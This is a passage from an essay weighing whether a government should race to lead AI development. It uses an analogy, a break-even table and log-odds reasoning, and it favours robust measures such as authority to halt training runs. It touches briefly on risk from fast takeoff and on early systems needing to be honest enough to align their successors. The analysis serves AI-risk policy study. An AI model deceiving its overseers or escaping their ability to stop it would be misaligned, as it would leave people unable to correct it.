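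A different defence accepts that the odds are poor. In a footnote to Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner says of muddling through that "it might be all we've got". If alignment is hopeless in a fast takeoff, no plan will help, so a planner may as well prepare for the case where effort can succeed. Doctors sometimes reason this way when a patient has either an untreatable disease or a treatable one, and give the drug for the treatable one. But if the patient might instead have a third illness, one that would pass with rest but that the drug would make fatal, the doctors need to know how likely each illness is.

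The defence works for measures that do little harm if the hopeful guess is wrong. Alignment research is worth funding even if it pays off only in a few possible futures, and so is protection for model weights. A race is more like the drug, because the government would also be racing if takeoff turned out to be slow and patience would have been enough. Suppose that racing raises the chance of a good outcome by 30 percentage points when takeoff is fast and alignment is tractable. With the three probabilities from the table above, it takes surprisingly little harm in all the other cases to cancel that gain:

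| Probability that both assumptions hold | Average loss in other cases that cancels the gain |
|---|---|
| 0.15 | 5 points |
| 0.25 | 10 points |
| 0.35 | 16 points |

Someone who favours racing could reply that it also helps in some of the other cases, for instance by keeping a more reckless country from winning. Racing might then do little harm on average, or even some good. This is a respectable argument, but it requires examining each of the other cases, and the planner who set them aside as hopeless has not done that.

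Christiano argues against assuming there is hope when things look bad, because people who do so end up planning for one specific and unlikely world. If alignment turns out to be easy, it will probably be easy in a way they didn't predict. He would rather maximise the log odds of success. On that scale, going from a 1 per cent chance to a 2 per cent chance counts about as much as going from 50 to 67, because each roughly doubles the ratio of success to failure. He advises looking for general and robust improvements, which let people use a lucky break wherever it comes from.

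The race-to-lead strategy depends more on luck. It works only if takeoff is fast enough to give the leader a decisive advantage but slow enough to supervise, the early systems are honest enough to align their successors, and the lead lasts until that alignment work is done. A government could prepare for a fast takeoff without betting on all of these conditions. It could decide in advance who has the authority to stop a training run, and pay for experiments to test whether alignment methods still work when the architecture changes. Both would be worth having whether takeoff lasted one year or ten.
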